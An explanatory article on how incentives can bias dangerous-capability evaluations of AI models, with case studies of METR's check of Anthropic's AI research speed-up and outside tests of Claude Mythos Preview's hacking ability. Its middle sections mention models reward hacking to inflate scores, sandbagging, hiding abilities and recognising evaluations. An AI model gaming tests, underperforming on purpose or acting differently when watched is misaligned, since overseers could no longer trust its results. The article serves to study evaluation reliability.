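# Incentive biases of dangerous-capability evaluators and how to check their calibration

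## How models are tested for dangerous capabilities, and what can bias the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and outside organisations run these tests on the most capable general-purpose models, often in the last weeks or days before release. The results influence whether the company releases the model, to whom, and with what protections. Each of these evaluators has reasons to prefer a high or a low result, so it matters which way their findings tend to err and how others could tell.

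The Washington think tank CSIS, in its primer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm. An excellent laboratory plan written by a model may help a trained team a good deal, but it brings a novice with no laboratory or materials hardly any closer to a weapon. A useful evaluation therefore specifies the harm, the kind of person who might attempt it and what that person already has. It then measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The study assessed the written protocols but didn't test whether anyone could carry them out.

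In most tests, the evaluator picks a set of tasks that stand in for the harm, lets the model attempt them and counts the successes. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that the evaluator uses to get the model's best performance.

The score is then compared with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or other action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, describes such policies as "if-then" commitments and finds that they differ between companies in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. The company that builds the model also sets the threshold and normally decides whether the model has crossed it.

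### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish results in system cards, released with new models, and in risk reports, where they argue how much risk their models pose. Several governments have institutes with their own testing teams, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside testers include consultancies, university researchers and specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study of November 2026, found 449 evaluation reports published by institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

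An institute or outside organisation can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes: the company opts in to an evaluation, or it commissions and pays for one. Either way, the company controls the terms. In September 2026, leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators closer, employee-like access as "embedded evaluators" (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that these fell short of the commitment. Developers are still rarely compelled to accept outside evaluation. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers, but only from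 2028.

### Noise, technical error and incentive bias

Calibration is how closely stated findings or probabilities match what later proves true. It can only be assessed over many judgements. If an institute gives each of a hundred models a 90% chance of lacking some ability, and about ninety of them do lack it, its judgements are well calibrated.

A single score can go wrong in several ways at once:

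reported score = true score + noise + technical error + incentive bias

The true score is the performance a capable user could get out of the model. Noise is the variation from one run to the next, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same prompt and because a short list of tasks may happen to suit the model or not. Noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, so averaging over more runs reduces it.

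Technical error comes from a flaw in the test or its set-up, and repeating the test does not reduce it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the common flaws. Scores come out too high when the test questions were in the model's training data, or when the model exploits a loophole to get credit for work it did not do (reward hacking). They come out too low when the model refuses the task, when the task is impossible as written, or when the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). These errors can be large. METR's initial results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

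Incentive bias is a tendency to err in one direction because the evaluator benefits from it, whether or not the evaluator intends to. For example, an evaluator who hopes for a low score may look harder for reward hacking, which inflates scores, than for impossible tasks, which lower them. Even if each correction is sound, the final score will be biased downward. Incentive bias thus works largely through which technical errors the evaluator looks for, so it is very hard to separate from those errors in any one test. Evidence for it has to come from a pattern, such as repeated errors in the evaluator's favour, or from a replication by a different party using the same or a comparable method.

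### What a failed test proves

A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test therefore sets a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because better tools, more training or a new way of prompting may turn a failure into a success. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws in a public benchmark. When another project gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic testing, treats a capability claim without its elicitation details as only a claim about a testing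 configuration.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out a danger from human misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the ability. If a skilled team with plenty of time and special access can't draw it out, a lone amateur probably can't either. The same result from two testers working for three days is much weaker evidence.

Extra effort helps less if the model conceals an ability. The theoretical paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves within its formal framework that a system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. A safety argument based on behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model cooperates. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for concealment by creating a situation in which high scores might block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those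 runs, its reasoning records contained clear signs that it recognised an evaluation, which makes the correct answers harder to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60 out of 100. A new model has a true score of 62, but the test has an elicitation gap of 5, meaning that a capable user could get 5 more points out of the model than the testers did. The developer reports 57, which is below the threshold, and releases the model without the stronger safeguards. Capable users can then get it to perform at 62.

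The same gap would not change the decision if the true score were 50 or 75. It changes the outcome only for models with true scores between 60 and 65, where the pressure to get a particular answer is also greatest. A careful developer could add an allowance for the gap, but would first need to estimate its size, which the UK institute has tried to measure by experiment.

Repeating the test does not correct a systematic error. Suppose scores are normally distributed around 57 with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run then has about a 16% chance of reaching 60. The average of nine runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, so its chance of reaching 60 is about 1 in 740. Averaging reduces the random variation but not the error, so the developer becomes much more confident in an inaccurate score.

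Selective publication alone can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a different model has a true score of 57, and its evaluator has no elicitation gap. The evaluator runs five separate tests of the same ability, each with the same 3 points of noise, and publishes only the highest score. All five scores are genuine, but the highest averages 60.5. The chance that at least one reaches 60 is 58%, and when that happens, the published score puts the model above a threshold it is really below.

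### What each evaluator stands to gain

| Evaluator | What pulls the result up (the model looks more dangerous) | What pulls the result down (the model looks less dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Investors and customers are drawn to powerful models; a public warning makes the company look responsible | A score below the threshold permits release on schedule and without costly safeguards |
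| Government institute | An alarming finding helps to justify the budget; ministers may welcome bad news about a foreign rival | The institute needs companies to keep granting access; ministers may want good news about domestic industry |
| Outside organisation | Alarming findings bring attention, and may please funders who worry about AI risk | Access, and for some organisations income, depends on the companies; a harsh finding may bring legal trouble |

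Companies have an incentive to understate their models' dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But companies also have an incentive to overstate capabilities. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models.

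The UK AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes freedom from conflicts of interest as an advantage of testing by governments and other third parties, including when they choose which risks to test. A government institute doesn't sell models, but it has an interest in protecting its budget and it answers to a government, and governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important.

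Outside organisations depend on the companies most directly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that fear of legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

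### Alarm and leniency

Commentators disagree about which incentive is stronger. Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the system favours alarming results. The press, company founders and social media respond most to new and frightening capabilities, and a finding makes almost as good a headline when a model does something in 1% of cases as in 50%. Evaluators therefore have a reason to build the tests most likely to produce such headlines. Developers benefit too, because a finding that a model can plan or scheme supports their claim to be on the way to human-level AI. They can promote these findings through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in the system card.

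Leicht also points out that the same donors often fund both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that campaign for evaluations to be used in regulation, so the policy groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Opponents can cite this funding overlap whether or not it has affected any result.

Leicht thinks evaluators will probably lose credibility as a result. Most findings have the form "the model did x under conditions y". Worried readers notice x, while sceptics notice that the testers arranged y to provoke it, and the company releases the model anyway. Leicht argues that evaluators should demand a halt if their results show serious present danger. But if the results only show a trend, which is closer to what Leicht believed at the time of writing, the drama around current models is overblown and people will take the next warning less seriously. The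 Belfer Center study partly supports the complaint about company inaction. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have acted on some of these without announcing it or crediting the evaluator.

Leicht argues from incentives and gives a few examples, but does not count how many alarming findings later proved false. The complaint is mainly about which tests evaluators run and which results become famous. This is the best-of-five problem, which can arise even when each score is correct.

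The opposing argument is that companies test their own models too leniently. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing would not be alone in deciding whether a plane with a structural problem could fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own clinical trials. The comparison explains why other industries separate the tester from the tested, but it isn't evidence of how AI companies' results have actually erred. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* comes closer, because it examines the published reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that the companies under-elicit their models, share too little for outsiders to tell how badly, and usually do not explain why the models' results, which often look strong, should indicate safety. Under-elicitation may be an ordinary technical error, but the missing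 explanations are harder to excuse that way, since a company that has set a threshold should be able to explain why a score falls short of it.

Both arguments can hold for the same company. It gains when its model looks powerful and loses when the model crosses the threshold, so in the example above its most convenient score is 59. One would expect results to understate the model's capabilities in tests that trigger safeguards and exaggerate them in other tests.

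### Choosing who builds the test

If every evaluator has some bias, one response is to choose the evaluator that best suits each test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four arrangements. A government institute can develop a test alone, which is expensive, but the institute is independent of the companies and has access to classified information. It can also bring in contractors, who add expertise but have to be coordinated. Institutes or companies can give grants to third parties, who are freer to experiment but are not closely supervised. Or the company can develop the test itself, since it has the expertise and the model, but it also has a conflict of interest.

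The memo sorts candidates in two steps, first by who is capable of developing a given test and then by who is suitable, using nine criteria that include specialist skill, secrecy, urgency, cost and the level of access to the model. Under the criterion that bears directly on bias, Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable government bodies to play a bigger role where preventing a harm is very important and both companies and third parties face other incentives. They don't assume third parties are neutral, since an organisation that relies on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. They also note that public agencies tend to spend cautiously and build specialist skills slowly. Their case for government institutes rests on independence from companies, so it is weaker where the pressure comes from the institute's own government.

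### Where bias can enter

An evaluator makes many decisions between thinking of a test and publishing the finding, and their preferences can affect any of them.

Bias can begin when someone chooses which harms to examine and which tasks will represent them. Easy tasks will produce a high score, and too narrow a range of tasks will make a model seem safe. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt.

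The score also depends on how much effort testers put in. A tester who has reached a score of 57 and would be content with it can stop there. Companies can also limit how much outside testers do. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. By restricting access, a developer can lower the score an outsider gets without having any say in the test.

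When analyzing the results, the evaluator decides which runs count. METR's review of GPT-5.4 more than halved the estimate, for good reasons. But an evaluator who reviews only unwelcome results that carefully will bias the findings. One safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis, outcome measure and analysis plan before the results are known.

Wording matters most when a score is near a threshold. If a model scores 57 against a threshold of 60, an evaluator can accurately write "the model scored below the threshold" or "the model scored within three points of the threshold on a test that probably understates its ability". The evaluator can also accurately write "we found no evidence that the model can do this", which many readers will take to mean that it cannot.

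Finally, someone decides what to publish. An evaluator may leave out tests because they were uninteresting, flawed or inconvenient, and readers cannot tell which reason applied. Some contracts with outside evaluators also give the company a redaction right, the power to remove non-public information before publication. The evaluator may then know of a result that would change a reader's estimate but not be allowed to publish it.

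## Anthropic's estimate of its own research speed-up, checked by METR

AI companies now use their own models for much of the research behind the next ones. If that makes research much faster, a model with dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore has a capability threshold for how much its own research has sped up. The company holds nearly all the evidence on whether it has crossed this threshold and also has to act on the answer.

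*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy. First, the company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Both conditions are hard to test. Capability has no natural unit, so the measured rate of improvement depends on the scale used, and nobody can observe how much progress the same company would have made in the same year without AI.

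METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about this risk in February and August 2026, and then made its own measurement.

### The staff survey in the February report

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and wanted the questions framed differently. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these.

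Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which presumably helped its case but could easily have been a slip. More seriously, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate AI research, perhaps doubling a team's pace, before it could fully automate the work.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the survey was not a good reason to believe it. If Anthropic had relied on a similar survey for a stronger model, it could easily have reached the wrong answer.

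Much of the other evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In April 2026, Anthropic said AI's acceleration of its research was "well short of" a doubling, but by August it was less sure. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models had saturated the best task-based tests, scoring too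 close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

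The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because the policy's threshold is also 2, and even more because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. A company that puts its current speed-up just below 2, with better models on the way, has to consider whether it already expects to pass 2, a question that "not yet" doesn't answer.

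METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

### How METR measured the pace

METR published this review on 5 November together with its own measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

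The measurement starts from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one number per model. METR placed the models on a timeline, including some that Anthropic never released. For the unreleased models, it could use the day when most employees got access.

METR then compared how fast the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it rose from October 2025 onwards. The estimate is the later rate divided by the earlier one. To use invented numbers, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9. A later rate of 20 points a year would make it 2.

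METR's main analysis gave a speed-up factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report. This implies that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the scale.

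The estimate depends heavily on the scale. Going from 60% to 70% on a benchmark may be a bigger or smaller step than going from 80% to 90%, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. The analyst has to assume how difficulty is spread, and changing that assumption stretches or compresses the part of the scale where the newest models are. When METR varied the assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not tell from the data which one was right.

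The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

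Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

The choice of baseline may also inflate the ratio. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. Under the policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, so if the 1.9 was measured against a slower period, that baseline would give a lower ratio.

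Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which METR could not publish. It is unclear how far this speed-up extends to open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

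### Why a range around 2 leaves room for motive

Reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company's preference can affect whether it reports a result above or below the threshold. If the range had been 1.1 to 1.6, any company would have had to report a result below the threshold, whatever it wanted. As it is, an analyst who wants a low estimate can use models from all developers and report 1.4, while one who wants a high estimate can choose a difficulty assumption that gives 2.5. Both choices are defensible, and neither analyst has to falsify anything or even notice the preference.

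The wording also leaves room for different conclusions. If 1.9 is treated as the middle of a probability distribution and the interval as its spread, the true ratio has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2, so "probably below 2" and "quite possibly above 2" are both accurate. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on which rule someone chooses. It had if a substantial chance of having passed 2 is enough, but not if the central estimate must reach 2.

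Anthropic could remove much of this freedom by fixing the analysis before the scores come in, as in a preregistered experiment. It would have to name the models to include, the baseline period, the difficulty assumption, the shape of the trend and the probability at which it would declare the threshold crossed. For the shape alone, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* considers several options, including a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential curve, and a line with at most one break. It uses a statistical criterion to decide whether to include the break. Such a rule helps because an analyst who picks the date of the break after seeing the data will tend to pick one that makes the change look large.

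If Anthropic chose its analysis in advance, it could no longer pick among defensible estimates after seeing which were above or below 2. It could still publish the alternatives next to the main result. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would remain, and the analysis might still rest on an unsuitable difficulty assumption.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Estimates from Anthropic's own researchers are much higher. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported producing 4 times as much with AI as without it. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa.

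Part of the difficulty is that the survey figure is ambiguous. Under the strict interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, on everything from meetings to thinking. The essay calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely. Some respondents may have meant something much narrower, such as finishing a coding task in a quarter of the usual time.

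METR has direct evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, it let experienced open-source software developers use AI on only a randomly chosen set of their tasks. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

The trial shows that feeling faster is poor evidence of being faster. It used models that are now old, and some of the developers had little experience with AI, so it doesn't show that AI slows Anthropic's staff down in 2026. By 2026, developers so strongly preferred working with AI that METR could not run another such trial. Their reluctance to give up AI is a sign that it had become more useful, but it left METR relying on self-reports again. Participants in a METR survey estimated that AI sped them up by a factor of around 2.

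Kwa tried a measure that doesn't depend on what people feel. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result is far below 8 because more code is of limited use without more ideas and experiments to go with it. Research also needs computing power, and for that Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

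pace of research = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power is held constant, speeding up researchers by a factor of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require speeding up researchers by a factor of about 3.5.

These figures assume that the extra code is as good as the old. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer in the same way, Kwa's estimate of the researcher speed-up falls to around 2, and the same formula then gives an overall pace of only about 1.4 to 1.5. Anthropic could narrow this down with internal data on what its code does.

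The poll answer of 12 is even harder to convert, because the result depends on an assumption that nobody has tested. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 would make research nearly 4 times as fast, well above anything METR measured, so the answer would be badly inflated. Cotra uses a model in which computing power limits researchers more and new ideas become harder to find. In that model, doubling the pace of progress may require researchers to work about 10 times faster, so 12 looks about right.

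### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The policy's other condition concerns what caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. It judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

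Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80%. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to run the experiments, and that extra computing power causes some of the acceleration. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company doubles its computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, research goes twice as fast, but AI alone would have made it only about 1.5 times as fast, which is slightly less than half of the increase. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is below 50%.

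This doesn't settle whether Anthropic met the condition. The company may have bought the computing power because AI had made it more valuable, and under the policy, AI need only be a plausible cause. Still, Tadepalli, an outsider, took one of METR's judgements, added an input and got a very different answer within a month. Such checks are useful because Tadepalli, unlike Anthropic and METR, had no stake in the threshold or in METR's estimate.

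### Leniency, honest uncertainty and the wish to look fast

The strongest evidence of leniency is the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote that its speed-up might have passed a factor of 2, but left that out of the public version. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published some weeks later, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That was true if the real figure was just under 2, but it left out some of what Anthropic knew. Both statements favored the conclusion that the company was below its threshold, though two statements are not much of a pattern.

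Honest uncertainty explains much of the rest. METR's team did not agree unanimously on a figure, even after eleven weeks with the data. In the private report, Anthropic leaned towards a lower number than its central estimate, so it did not privately believe that it had crossed the line. It also gave that private version to an evaluator that could tell the public how it differed from the public one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the August report with disclosing a lot that Anthropic did not have to, some of it alarming.

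Short statements also lose their caveats when nobody has a motive to omit them. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding in one line, saying that development was happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and gave no range. But Anthropic had 186 pages, so lack of space is a weaker explanation for any caveats it left out.

The company also stood to gain from looking fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may well pay more for a developer whose progress is accelerating. This can't explain the August wording, which made Anthropic look slower, but it might have influenced the company's later statements. In its securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate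 of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows Anthropic to rely on a forecast, and a company that does so may be more cautious than one that waits for proof. But relying on a forecast also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that METR had found a doubling, or that its own August statement had been too low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Others can score the forecast later only if Anthropic records what pace it expects and by when.

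On balance, Anthropic seems to have made the August estimate honestly but reported it too leniently. There is less reason to suspect that METR was looking for an alarming number, since its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

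The missing material concerns the most disputed points. As Cotra points out, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing, so readers can't compare them directly with Tadepalli's argument about computing power. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows roughly where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have chosen the same one as METR.

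Outsiders also cannot check some of the published numbers. METR worked from Anthropic's records and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores that raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 therefore come from Anthropic's own tests, which nobody outside the company has repeated.

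## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, checked by others

In August 2026, Anthropic made its research speed-up sound smaller than it may have been. Four months earlier, critics had suspected it of exaggerating how dangerous a model was. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

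Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a leap in both discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). An attacker needs both, but the evidence of a leap is much better for exploit development.

### The evidence Anthropic published

Anthropic's clearest number concerned exploit development. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a test that Anthropic had also given to its older model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the test used 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already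 found, and the test left out some of a real browser's defences, so the 72% doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview would succeed against ordinary Firefox users. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself.

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and browser. Unknown flaws make a good test because the model can't have memorised them from its training data. But more than 99% of them were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so readers had to rely on a sample. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic extrapolated from these results to the rest.

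Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some undisclosed findings. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and finding a different document that produces the same string is practically impossible. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then, no one can tell from the hash whether the flaw the document describes is serious, or even real.

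### A warning that doubles as advertising

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling customers that it is powerful. OpenAI faced this complaint in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. It published a small version but withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August. That August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a rough equivalent of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

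Critics remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm that brought the company a lot of publicity. The outcome is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems, because OpenAI had not said in February 2019 how much misuse, and by when, would prove it right. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the researchers behind GPT-2.

In April 2026, Anthropic had plenty to gain from a similar announcement. Its launch partners are the sort of customers any AI company wants. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. The restriction also kept most sceptics from testing the model. Marcus quotes one who suspected it was overhyped in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*: "Oh, we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself."

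On the other hand, a company that only wanted attention could have released the model to every paying customer, which would also have made headlines. Anthropic gave up that revenue for a time, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. This cost more than a press release would have, but it is hard to say how much more, since credits are probably cheaper to provide than their list price suggests and the programme may win business later.

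Defenders also needed time. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and fixing a flaw is slow because someone has to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement.

None of this settles whether the claims were accurate. A true warning can be excellent advertising, and a sincere one can be exaggerated.

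### How to replicate a capability finding

When a second team repeats a test with the same model and tasks, it can find out whether the first result came from luck, selective reporting, or mistakes in running the test or counting the results. It can't expose a flaw in the tasks this way, because it uses the same ones. If the missing defences made the Firefox test too easy, the test will still be too easy when another team repeats it. Help Net Security reports that nobody has independently replicated that test.

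Testing the same model on new tasks can show that the ability extends beyond the examples its developer chose. If the model does poorly, the result is ambiguous, because the ability may be narrow, the new tasks may be harder, or the second team may be worse at elicitation.

Testers can check whether the new model is unusually capable by giving other models the same tasks. If older or cheaper models can do them too, there is little point in restricting the new one. But the comparison is fair only if every model gets the same help. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can easily give a rival model hints that the first model didn't have.

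### New tests of the same model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used the institute's own tasks. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

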